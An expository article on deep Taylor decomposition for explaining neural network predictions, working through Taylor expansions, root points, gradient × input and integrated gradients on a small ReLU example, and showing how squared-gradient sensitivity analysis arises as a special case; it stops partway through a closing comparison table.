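# Deep Taylor decomposition of neural network predictions and its relation to sensitivity analysis

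## What does it mean to explain one prediction by its inputs?

Deep Taylor decomposition explains a single prediction of a neural network. Given an image and a network's score for the class "cat", the method divides that score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using a Taylor expansion at each neuron. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The paper also discusses sensitivity analysis, an older and simpler technique that scores each input by the square of the output's derivative with respect to that input. Sensitivity analysis is a special case of a Taylor expansion of the whole network, but not of the layer-by-layer procedure.

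### Networks, neurons and gradients

A feed-forward neural network is a function that consists of many small, similar units, the neurons, in successive layers. Numbers enter at the input layer (for an image, the pixel values), pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output as a score. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds a further number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The neuron's result is its activation. In a ReLU neuron, short for rectified linear unit, the nonlinear function keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one by zero:

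$$x_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input to neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$, and $b_j$ is the bias. The beginners' notes *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describe the bias as a threshold: with a bias of −5, the weighted sum has to exceed 5 before the neuron produces anything. Training sets the weights and biases, and explanation comes afterwards, when they are fixed.

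Our running example is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two hidden ReLU neurons. Its output is the sum of the two hidden activations.

| | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Bias | Activation at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 |

The output to explain is 4 + 1 = 5. Montavon and colleagues begin their derivation with networks of this type, which have one layer of ReLU neurons, sum the neurons' outputs, and have no bias above zero. The condition on the biases guarantees that an input of all zeros gives an output of zero, and the method will need such a point.

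The gradient of the output is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. Each is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Near (3, 1) both hidden neurons are active, so the output equals $(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 2x_2) = 2x_1 - 1$, and the gradient is (2, 0). If $x_1$ rises by 0.1, the output rises to 5.2. If $x_2$ rises by 0.1, neuron 1 rises by 0.2, neuron 2 falls by 0.2, and the output stays at 5.

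This holds only near the input. If $x_1$ stays at 3 and $x_2$ rises above 1.5, neuron 2 becomes inactive, and the output then increases by 2 for every unit of $x_2$. An input whose derivative is zero at one point can therefore still affect the output strongly at another.

### Two questions about a car

The question of which inputs were important to a prediction is ambiguous. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) distinguishes two versions of it, using the example of a network that detects cars. The first is "what makes this image a car?", and answering it requires accounting for the score itself. The second is "what makes this image more/less a car?", which asks how the score would change if the image changed a little. The gradient describes that change.

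The pixels that most affect a score when changed can differ from the pixels that support the classification. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a photograph that a network correctly classifies as "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Changing the flower pixels to restore the hidden parts would most probably raise the score, so a method based on derivatives would mark the flowers. But the red comb and the wattle support the classification, not the flowers. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but the mechanism is general, because pixels that stand in the way of a higher score also have large derivatives.

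*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) includes a regression example in which three of the variables have linear effects, and the gradient consistently assigns each of them a score close to one. A linear effect has the same slope everywhere, so a variable with a value near zero, which adds almost nothing to a particular prediction, gets the same score as it would with a large value.

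The derivative is still a valid explanation when a scientist wants to know how the output would change if the input changed slightly. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos whose state circles in one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The gradient scores are low on each lobe and peak in the region between them, where a small change easily switches the state to the other lobe. That is the right result for a question about sensitivity, and weather forecasters compute an equivalent quantity, adjoint sensitivity, for their physical models.

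According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), measuring the effect of a tiny change in an input and measuring the effect of removing it amount to the same task only for linear models. A linear function has a constant slope, so the effect of a tiny change can be scaled up exactly to give the effect of removal. In a network with ReLU neurons, the slope changes as the input is removed, so the same scaling gives only an approximation.

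Deep Taylor decomposition tries to answer questions like "what makes this image a car?" It gives each input a number called its relevance, which is the share of the prediction score that the method assigns to that input. The full set of relevances is a heatmap, which for images we can draw as a picture of the same size as the original. In the tutorial's example, a network classifies a photograph as "boat", and the pixels with high relevance appear in red.

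### Conditions on a heatmap

Montavon and colleagues state three definitions to specify which lists of numbers count as a division of the score. They consider a function $f$ that is never negative, where $f(x) = 0$ means that the image $x$ does not contain the object and a positive value means that the object is present with some probability or in some amount. $R_p(x)$ denotes the relevance of pixel $p$.

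- A heatmap is *conservative* if the relevances add up to the score: $\sum_p R_p(x) = f(x)$ for every $x$.
- A heatmap is *positive* if no relevance is below zero: $R_p(x) \geq 0$ for every $x$ and every $p$.
- A heatmap is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive.

If the score is zero, a consistent heatmap is zero everywhere, because non-negative numbers can add up to zero only if each of them is zero. Conservation alone would allow a blank image to have a relevance of +3 on one pixel and −3 on another.

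The first condition is fairly uncontroversial. It comes from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, in which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea of dividing a classifier's score among pixels. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a close equivalent called "completeness", which requires the scores of the inputs to sum to the prediction minus the prediction at some baseline input. Completeness and conservation coincide when the prediction at the baseline is zero.

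Positivity is more open to dispute. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a model in which no pixel is evidence against the object. Bach and colleagues had earlier allowed negative relevance, which they treated as evidence against the class. They also gave a counterexample to show that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation. Hidden neuron 2 of the example network, which computes 3 − 2 = 1, can illustrate the same point. Dividing the 1 in proportion to the absolute size of the two terms gives 0.6 to $x_1$ and 0.4 to $x_2$. Assigning each input its own term gives 3 and −2. Both divisions conserve the total. Bach and colleagues found the first kind unrealistic for many classification problems, because every input then counts in favor of the result, and considered the second more plausible. But under the later definition only the first is consistent, because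 the second includes a negative relevance.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller show a text that a network correctly classified as medicine although it contains the words "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle". A signed heatmap marks those words as evidence against the class, which a heatmap without negative values cannot do. Positivity therefore seems to be a modeling assumption rather than a requirement for any good explanation. It is reasonable for a detector that adds up evidence for an object, but doubtful for other tasks.

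Suppose one accepts both conditions anyway. They still leave the heatmap almost entirely open, as Montavon and colleagues point out with two deliberately silly procedures. The first spreads the score evenly over all $d$ pixels:

$$R_p(x) = \frac{1}{d}\, f(x) \quad \text{for every } p$$

The second gives everything to the first pixel:

$$R_p(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is the first pixel} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

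Both procedures are consistent. For the example network, they give (2.5, 2.5) and (5, 0), and any two non-negative numbers that sum to 5 would also be consistent. The heatmap (5, 0) even looks reasonable, because the output near (3, 1) depends only on $x_1$. One would have to see the same procedure assign all the relevance to the top-left corner of every photograph to notice that it ignores the network completely.

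For one class of functions, it seems obvious how to divide the score among the pixels. In the journal version of the paper, *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues consider scores that are already sums of positive functions, each of a single pixel, $f(x) = \sum_p \sigma_p(x_p)$. The relevance of a pixel is then its term in the sum. If the pixel has an "off" value at which its term is zero, the relevance also equals the drop in the score when one switches that pixel off.

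The example network is not of this kind, because its hidden neurons mix the inputs. If we measure each input's contribution by setting it to zero, the result depends on the order in which we remove the inputs. Removing $x_2$ first leaves the output at 5, and then removing $x_1$ drops it to 0, which gives $x_1$ a score of 5 and $x_2$ a score of 0. In the opposite order, removing $x_1$ takes the output from 5 to 1, and removing $x_2$ takes it from 1 to 0, so the scores are 4 and 1. Both (5, 0) and (4, 1) are consistent heatmaps, so consistency does not single out one explanation even when the scores are computed from the network.

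The definitions allow more than one heatmap, and Montavon and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to narrow the choice to one by listing every desirable property. They propose to let the choice of algorithm, for instance one with a mathematical model behind it, implicitly settle what the definitions leave open, and they keep consistency as a check on the result. A consistent heatmap is therefore only as convincing as the reasoning behind the algorithm that produced it. Sarpong and Commey argue that no method of this family is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

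### The gap the method was meant to fill

In 2015, one of the two ways to build such a procedure was the functional approach, which treats the network as a single function $f$ and ignores how its neurons connect. Sensitivity analysis and Taylor expansion of $f$ are both functional approaches. They have a clear mathematical meaning, but for a large network the Taylor expansion requires searching for a suitable reference input, which is slow and may fail.

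Message-passing approaches instead start with the output score and send portions of it back through the network's connections, following a fixed rule at each neuron, until they reach the pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues published in July 2015, works this way. It is fast, and its rules conserve the total at every layer, but conservation does not determine the rules. Bach and colleagues defined their scheme as a set of constraints that different algorithms could satisfy. Montavon and colleagues, a largely overlapping group, later called the choice of rules mainly heuristic and said it lacked "a strong theoretical justification".

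The 2015 paper was an attempt to reconcile the two approaches. It followed the example of error backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, which can be described either as computing the gradient of a function or as passing messages backwards by the chain rule. Both descriptions give the same numbers. If relevance could also be described in both ways, the propagation rules would follow from a principle instead of trial and error.

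The paper first appeared online in December 2015, and the journal *Pattern Recognition* published a revised version, online in November 2016 and in its 2017 volume. (Sebastian Bach, named on the first version, appears as Sebastian Lapuschkin on the second.) Between the two versions, a short workshop paper, *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, described the strategy most plainly. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) start with a single neuron, a case simple enough that they accept a first-order Taylor expansion as the correct decomposition. They then restrict the permitted inputs and add layers, changing the original method as little as they can. This replaces one hard expansion of the whole network with many easy ones, each for a single neuron.

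## How does a Taylor expansion divide a prediction among the inputs?

The Taylor formula is easier to follow when applied to the whole network than to one neuron at a time. However, the difficulties with this are the main reason deep Taylor decomposition works layer by layer.

### The first-order expansion

Let $x$ be the input to explain and $\tilde{x}$ a second input, the expansion point, which we are free to choose. Suppose we move in a straight line from $\tilde{x}$ to $x$ while $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The score along the way is $g(t) = f(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x}))$, and by the chain rule its slope is

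$$g'(t) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,(x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

where the derivatives are those at the point we have reached. If the slope kept its starting value $g'(0)$ the whole way, the score would change by exactly $g'(0)$ between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$. Usually the slope changes, and a correction $\varepsilon$ has to cover the difference:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \varepsilon$$

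This is the first-order Taylor expansion of $f$ at $\tilde{x}$. Each term of the sum contains the change in a single input, so Montavon and colleagues read it as the relevance of that input:

$$R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

An input receives relevance if its value differs from its value at $\tilde{x}$ and the score is sensitive to it at $\tilde{x}$. Taylor decomposition applies the expansion once, to the whole network function.

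The zero-order term, $f(\tilde{x})$, and the correction are not assigned to any input. The zero-order term is the network's score at the expansion point. If that score is 2 and the prediction is 5, the inputs' shares and the correction add up to 3. Choosing a root point, where $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, removes the zero-order term.

The other part is $\varepsilon$, which for a smooth function collects the second-order and higher-order terms. For example, $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ equals 3 at the input (3, 1). Expanding around the root at the origin gives both inputs zero relevance, because both derivatives are zero there, so $\varepsilon$ is 3. This value comes from the product of the two inputs, and there is no obvious way to divide it between them. Most higher-order terms in an image classifier also involve several pixels at once, which is why Montavon and colleagues leave them out. Without these terms,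 the heatmap is conservative only if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

Even with no zero-order term and no error, the shares depend on the root. The function $x_1 + x_2$ has the value 4 at (3, 1), and a first-order expansion of it is exact everywhere:

| Root point | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1), the nearest root | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 |

A root point is a statement about what to compare the input with, and the mathematics of the expansion does not supply it.

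### A formula from labor economics

Economists had used the linear version of this formula for decades. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, introduced it to their field as a way to take apart the pay gap between men and women. (The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had devised a similar decomposition in 1955.) One fits a linear wage equation to the men and another to the women, with coefficients $b_m$ and $b_f$ for characteristics such as experience. With bars for group averages, the gap in average log wages is

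$$\bar{Y}_m - \bar{Y}_f = \sum_j b_{m,j}\,(\bar{X}_{m,j} - \bar{X}_{f,j}) + \sum_j (b_{m,j} - b_{f,j})\,\bar{X}_{f,j}$$

The first sum is the part of the gap explained by differences in characteristics. Each term is a slope times a difference, like a relevance, with the women's averages as the expansion point. The second sum is the unexplained part, which some economists interpret as discrimination. It has no counterpart in the explanation of a network, because that involves only one function.

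*The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, a set of lecture notes by Oaxaca (2009), examines a salary gap of 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) between male and female American college professors. Differences in characteristics explain 17.6 log points, including 7.4 for experience and 4.9 for publications. One could equally take the women's equation as the norm, which would generally change the explained and unexplained parts but not their sum. Some of the finer shares are even less stable. Academic degrees contribute −19.3 log points to the unexplained part if the reference category is "no advanced degree", and −1.1 if it is a PhD. Oaxaca calls the choice of category entirely arbitrary. Taylor decomposition has a similar weakness, since the total can be right while the individual shares depend on the chosen reference.

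Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, derived Oaxaca's formula as a first-order Taylor expansion and extended it to nonlinear models, such as those for yes-or-no outcomes. They also found that the decomposition of a nonlinear model always leaves a remainder unless its basis is ad hoc or circular. The term "Taylor decomposition" comes from their paper, and Montavon and colleagues cite the idea as a theoretical foundation for assigning relevance.

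Three years later, Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, got rid of the remainder by averaging each derivative along the line between the two points:

$$R_j = (x_j - \tilde{x}_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x})\big)\, dt$$

These terms add up exactly to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$ because they sum to the integral of the slope $g'(t)$. In work on neural networks, the same formula is called integrated gradients. On the path from the origin to (3, 1) in the example network, only hidden neuron 2 is active for the first fifth, and the gradient is (1, −2). After that, both neurons are active and the gradient is (2, 0). The average gradient is (1.8, −0.4), so the relevances are (5.4, −0.4). They sum to 5, but one is negative, so the heatmap is conservative without being consistent.

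Bach and colleagues applied the Taylor expansion to image classifiers in their paper on layer-wise relevance propagation. The expansion compares the image with a root. Their classifiers give positive scores when the object is present and negative ones when it is absent, so a root lies on the boundary between the two answers, and they describe it as a state of maximal uncertainty. Montavon and colleagues use the same formula, but their scores never fall below zero, so a root is an image without the object.

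### What makes a root point good

Montavon and colleagues use a cartoon to illustrate a good root point. A classifier labels a photograph "building", and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is an image of the building alone, and multiplying it by the gradient gives a heatmap of the building without its surroundings.

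To turn this into mathematics, they ask for a root as close as possible to the original, for instance the solution of

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \xi \in \mathcal{X}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of permitted inputs. Bach and colleagues give a second reason for staying close, which is that the error of a Taylor expansion tends to shrink with the distance. They also suggest a cheaper search: take other images whose scores have the opposite sign, and look for the zero on the line between each of them and $x$. If there are several suitable roots, one can average the results.

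Where the function is smooth and crosses zero, choosing the nearest root also ensures that no relevance is negative. The gradient at that root points in the same direction as $x - \tilde{x}$, because otherwise moving along the surface of roots would lead to a root closer to $x$. Each derivative therefore equals $\lambda (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$, with the same $\lambda \geq 0$ for every input, and the relevance is $\lambda (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)^2$. Montavon and colleagues state this result for continuously differentiable functions.

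Expanding at a root does not help much, however, when the score is never negative. If such a function is smooth, it has a minimum at every root, so its gradient there is zero, which makes every relevance zero. A ReLU network avoids this only because it has kinks. At a kink, the gradient depends on the side of approach, and the convention is to take it from the side where the neuron is active. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) does this explicitly for a single neuron by placing the reference point where the neuron's value is still positive but infinitesimally small.

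### The nearest root of the example network

Bach and colleagues warn that the gradient at $x$ need not point to a nearby root, so following it down to zero may not lead to one. Near (3, 1) the example network computes $2x_1 - 1$, which would reach zero at $x_1 = 0.5$ with $x_2$ still at 1. But the output at (0.5, 1) is 1.5, because hidden neuron 2 switches off when $x_1$ drops below 2, and from there the output falls at only half the rate.

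For the output to be zero, both hidden neurons have to be inactive, which requires $x_1 + 2x_2 \leq 1$ and $x_1 \leq 2x_2$. The closest point to (3, 1) that satisfies both conditions is the corner (0.5, 0.25), where both hold with equality. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ is (2.5, 0.75). Four gradients meet at this corner, one for each combination of active neurons:

| Active neurons | Gradient | Relevances | Sum |
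|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 0) | (5, 0) | 5 |
| Only neuron 1 | (1, 2) | (2.5, 1.5) | 4 |
| Only neuron 2 | (1, −2) | (2.5, −1.5) | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Only the first row accounts for the whole score. It is also the right row to use, because both neurons stay active from (3, 1) to the corner and the score falls evenly from 5 to 0. The gradient (2, 0) is not parallel to (2.5, 0.75), so the argument for smooth functions does not apply, although the relevances happen to be non-negative here.

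The first row was exact because the gradient doesn't change between the two points. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces, and on each piece it equals a linear function plus a constant. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) define the linear region of an input as all the points with the same gradient that can be reached from the input without passing through a point with a different gradient. Inside this region, the gradient is constant, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. Outside it, they note, the error has no bound, since the gradient in another region may be completely different. The expansion point therefore has to lie in the input's linear region, or on its edge if we take the gradient from the inside.

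This rules out some genuine roots. Sixt and Landgraf object that even the origin, which is a root when no bias is above zero, can be useless for the expansion because neurons with negative biases are switched off there. In the example, neuron 1 receives a total of −1 at the origin, so it is switched off. Even with the gradient from the active side of neuron 2, the relevances are (3, −2), which add up to only 1 of the 5.

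### Why the search fails in large networks

Often the linear region containing the input has no root, even on its boundary, and an expansion at a root in another region can miss part of the prediction. For example, let $f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x - 1)$, which is 3 + 2 = 5 at $x = 3$. The nearest root is 0. Just above it, only the first neuron is active and the slope is 1, so the relevance is 1 × 3 = 3. The expansion misses the other 2 because they come from the second neuron, which is off at the root.

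Something similar probably happened when Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest-root method on images of handwritten digits. Their network summed the outputs of a single layer of 400 hidden neurons. Instead of an exact root, they used the nearest point at which the score was below a tenth of its original value. The heatmaps were mostly positive and concentrated on few pixels, but a large fraction of the relevance was missing. The zero-order term can account for a shortfall of only about a tenth of the original score. The rest has to come from changes in the gradient between that point and the image. A plain sum of ReLU neurons is convex, meaning that its slope along any line never decreases, so a first-order expansion at a lower-scoring point can fall short of the score but never exceed it.

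Convexity makes the search easy for that network, because the inputs with a score of zero form a convex set with a single nearest point. Further layers with negative weights destroy this property. The search may then stop at a root that is closer than its neighbors but not the nearest overall, or find none. For every image to be explained, the search also has to proceed in small steps, each of which requires running the network and computing its gradient.

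Even if the search finds the nearest root, that root may look the same as the original image, because small, carefully chosen changes known as adversarial perturbations can alter a network's output drastically. The building would still be there, and $x - \tilde{x}$ would be a faint pattern with no meaning for a human viewer. The optimization problem was meant to remove the object and change nothing else, but in a network vulnerable to such perturbations, its solution can satisfy every formal condition without removing the object.

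The gradient also causes problems. In deep networks it can vary erratically between neighboring inputs even where the score is accurate, which makes the heatmap noisy. Sixt and Landgraf, who collect these objections from the papers on deep Taylor decomposition, suspect that the more general cause is the tiny size of the network's linear regions. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the network. If the regions are that small, a root far enough from the input to lack the object is unlikely to lie in the region where the expansion is valid.

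### Gradient × input

For one class of networks there is a root that needs no search. Suppose that all biases are zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number $t$ then multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by $t$. A ReLU neuron passes the factor on, since it changes no signs, and the same happens in each later layer. The result is

$$f(t x) = t f(x) \quad \text{for all } t \geq 0$$

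No neuron switches on or off along the way, so the whole line from $x$ down to the origin, except for the origin itself, lies in one linear region. Montavon and colleagues use this in their 2017 tutorial to place the expansion point at $\epsilon x$, a scaled-down copy of the input, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The gradient at $\epsilon x$ is the same as at $x$, and the expansion has no error:

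$$f(x) = \epsilon f(x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,(x_p - \epsilon x_p)$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the zero-order term $\epsilon f(x)$ disappears, and what remains is

$$f(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\, x_p, \qquad R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\, x_p$$

This is gradient × input, which requires only one evaluation of the gradient, at the input itself. The tutorial describes the two factors as sensitivity and saliency, so a feature is relevant if it is present in the data and affects the model's output. If black pixels have the value zero, they never receive any relevance, however much the network may depend on their being black.

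The formula uses the gradient of the full network, so it does not reduce the noise. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) give some indication of the effect in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. They trained classifiers with a penalty on relevance in the background of the image, computing that relevance with either layer-wise relevance propagation or gradient × input. On chest X-rays with misleading marks in the background, the classifier reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) of 0.775 with layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.417 with gradient × input. On photographs of dogs, the two methods did about equally well. The experiment does not isolate noise as the cause, but it suggests that having the right total is not enough.

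Most networks have biases, and then the total is not right either. For the example network, gradient × input gives 2 × 3 = 6 to $x_1$ and 0 × 1 = 0 to $x_2$, although the output is 5. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, account for the difference. A bias acts like the weight of an additional input, so one can differentiate the score with respect to the biases $b$ as well:

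$$f(x) = \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\, x_p + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}\, b_j$$

Raising the bias of neuron 1 by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, so the derivative of the output with respect to that bias is 1. That bias is −1 and the other is 0, so multiplying each bias by its derivative and adding the results gives the missing −1. According to *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019), this second sum changes only when the input enters another linear region. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) arranges the input and bias terms in a table with one row per class, one column per input and a final column for all the biases together. The row for the example would be (6, 0, −1).

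The nearest root gave (5, 0), which in effect assigns the bias of −1 to $x_1$. Gradient × input leaves the bias unassigned. In a trained network the unassigned amount can be large, because the normalization steps between layers also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

They also proved that no method can, for every piecewise linear function, produce heatmaps that are constant within each linear region and still let one recover the score from the heatmap and the input. This is because a linear function of $d$ inputs has $d$ slopes and a constant, while a heatmap has only $d$ values. Integrated gradients lacks the first property. In their example, a function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With the origin as baseline, the input (4, 4) gets relevances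 of 10 and 6, while (1.5, 1.5) gets 2.5 and 3.5. The order of the two inputs reverses, although the gradient is (3, 1) at both points.

Srinivas and Fleuret consider this counter-intuitive, and it is if the goal is to learn how to change the score. But it seems defensible as an account of where the score came from, since most of the score of 6 at (1.5, 1.5) built up in the region where $x_2$ has the larger slope.

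## In what sense is sensitivity analysis a special case?

Sensitivity analysis needs only the gradient at the input. A common version squares each partial derivative:

$$R_p(x) = \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big)^2$$

The gradient of the example network at (3, 1) is (2, 0), so the scores are (4, 0). Computing them takes one backward pass through the network and no root search.

The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient:

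$$\sum_p R_p(x) = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

In the example this total is 4 and the output is 5. Neither number determines the other. Adding 100 to the network's output would leave every sensitivity score unchanged, while doubling the output would quadruple the scores. Montavon and colleagues therefore describe sensitivity analysis in their tutorial as an explanation of the function's "local slope" and not of its value. The slope is the rate at which the output rises when the input moves in the direction of the gradient. In the example the output rises by 2 per unit of distance, and sensitivity analysis divides the square of that rate, 4, among the inputs.

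### Earlier uses of derivatives

Ecologists were ranking the inputs of neural networks this way well before image classifiers became the main application. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods for ecological models in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*. One, which they named PaD, calculates the partial derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, and another uses the connection weights. The term "sensitivity analysis" had a broader meaning in that field than it has here. *Two-way interaction of input variables in the sensitivity analysis*, also by Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, applies it to several methods of determining the importance of inputs, and extends PaD from single inputs to pairs. Montavon and colleagues cite the 2003 comparison as their source for the squared derivative.

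Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) kept the sign of the derivatives. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they explained a prediction by the gradient of the predicted class probability, an approach they called similar in spirit to sensitivity analysis. They tested it on a model that uses counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound is mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations). When they ranked the substructures by average derivative over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten already known to cause mutagenicity were near the top. The five known to counteract it had an average rank of 138.

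Epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, usually had positive derivatives, but the explanations of individual compounds showed that the derivatives for epoxides were slightly negative in almost all steroids. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. Squaring the derivatives would have made the general ranking much less useful, because substructures with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.3 would both score 0.09.

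For images, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel and, for color images, the largest such value across the three color channels. They interpreted a large value as meaning that a small change to the pixel would affect the class score a lot. Their formula does not multiply the gradient by the image, although the 2015 paper on deep Taylor decomposition describes their method that way. The later tutorial lists their work under sensitivity analysis, which fits better.

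Simonyan and colleagues also used these maps to locate objects, although they had trained the network only on image labels, not object positions. They marked the most and least sensitive pixels, used a color-based segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest of the object, and drew a box around the result. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which used position data. So derivatives can carry a fair amount of information about where an object is, even though they do not account for the score.

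Squared derivatives are still used for questions that dividing the score among the inputs would not help answer. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, study networks that predict the next values of several time series from their past. They prove that one variable's past value directly causes another variable exactly when an average squared derivative is above zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that no variable affects another instantly and that hidden variables create no spurious dependencies. In general, the derivative is taken of the log-probability of the next value. With Gaussian noise of constant variance, it reduces to the derivative of the prediction.

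The average is essential here, because the derivative at a single input can be zero despite a dependence, as it is for $x_2$ at (3, 1) in the example network. Squaring ensures that positive and negative derivatives do not cancel in the average. (In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the quantity with layer-wise relevance propagation, partly because raw gradients are noisy.)

### Moving the expansion point next to the input

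Simonyan and colleagues already justified their saliency maps with a first-order Taylor expansion at the image itself. But if the expansion point $\tilde{x}$ equals the input $x$, then $x - \tilde{x}$ is zero, so every first-order term is zero and the zero-order term contains the entire score. They used the derivatives in the expansion as the explanation, not the terms.

Montavon and colleagues obtain nonzero terms by moving the expansion point slightly away from the input:

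$$\xi = x - \delta\, \nabla f(x)$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. This is a step in the direction of steepest descent: of all steps of the same small length, it lowers the score the most. The derivation then takes three lines.

1. The definition of $\xi$ fixes the difference in each input: $x_p - \xi_p = \delta\, \partial f / \partial x_p$.
2. Suppose that $f$ is linear between $\xi$ and $x$. The gradient at $\xi$ is then the same as at $x$, and the error $\varepsilon$ is zero.
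3. Each first-order term is the derivative at $\xi$ times the difference, which is $\delta\, (\partial f / \partial x_p)^2$.

Putting these into the Taylor formula gives

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_p \delta \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big)^2$$

The relevances are the sensitivity scores multiplied by $\delta$. Since $\delta$ is the same for every input, it does not affect how the inputs compare with one another.

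For the example network, let $\delta = 0.01$. The gradient is (2, 0), so the expansion point is (2.98, 1), where the output is 4.96. The first-order terms are (0.04, 0), or 0.01 times the sensitivity scores (4, 0). Adding the zero-order term, 4.96, gives the network's output of 5.

For a ReLU network, the linearity assumption holds exactly if the step is small enough to stay inside one linear region, which is always possible unless the input lies on a boundary between regions. For smooth functions, it holds in the limit as $\delta \to 0$. The function $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at (3, 1) again serves as an example, with gradient (1, 3) and sensitivity scores (1, 9). With $\delta = 0.01$, the expansion point is (2.99, 0.97), and the gradient there is (0.97, 2.99). The first-order terms are (0.0097, 0.0897), and the expansion's error is 0.0003. Dividing the terms by $\delta$ gives (0.97, 8.97). With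 $\delta = 0.001$, the divided terms are (0.997, 8.997).

A zero gradient is a more serious problem because it gives no direction of descent, so $\xi$ coincides with $x$. Baehrens and colleagues discuss a case where a confident prediction has a zero gradient. Three clusters of points lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the other two. At the center of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum, so all the derivatives are zero even though the horizontal position determines the class. They suggest using second derivatives to find the direction in which the probability changes fastest. This identifies the horizontal axis without favoring left or right, which is correct here because moving either way changes the class. Second derivatives do not help if the probability is completely flat around the input.

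### Where the square comes from

One of the two factors in the square is the derivative that appears in every Taylor term. The other comes from the direction of the step, and a different direction would replace it with something else. The same three lines of algebra show what happens for two other small steps. Hidden neuron 1, with weights (1, 2) and input (3, 1), makes the difference visible:

| Step from $x$ to $\xi$ | First-order term | Scores for neuron 1, divided by $\delta$ | Method |
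|---|---|---|---|
| $-\delta\, \nabla f(x)$ | $\delta\, (\partial f/\partial x_p)^2$ | (1, 4) | Squared sensitivity |
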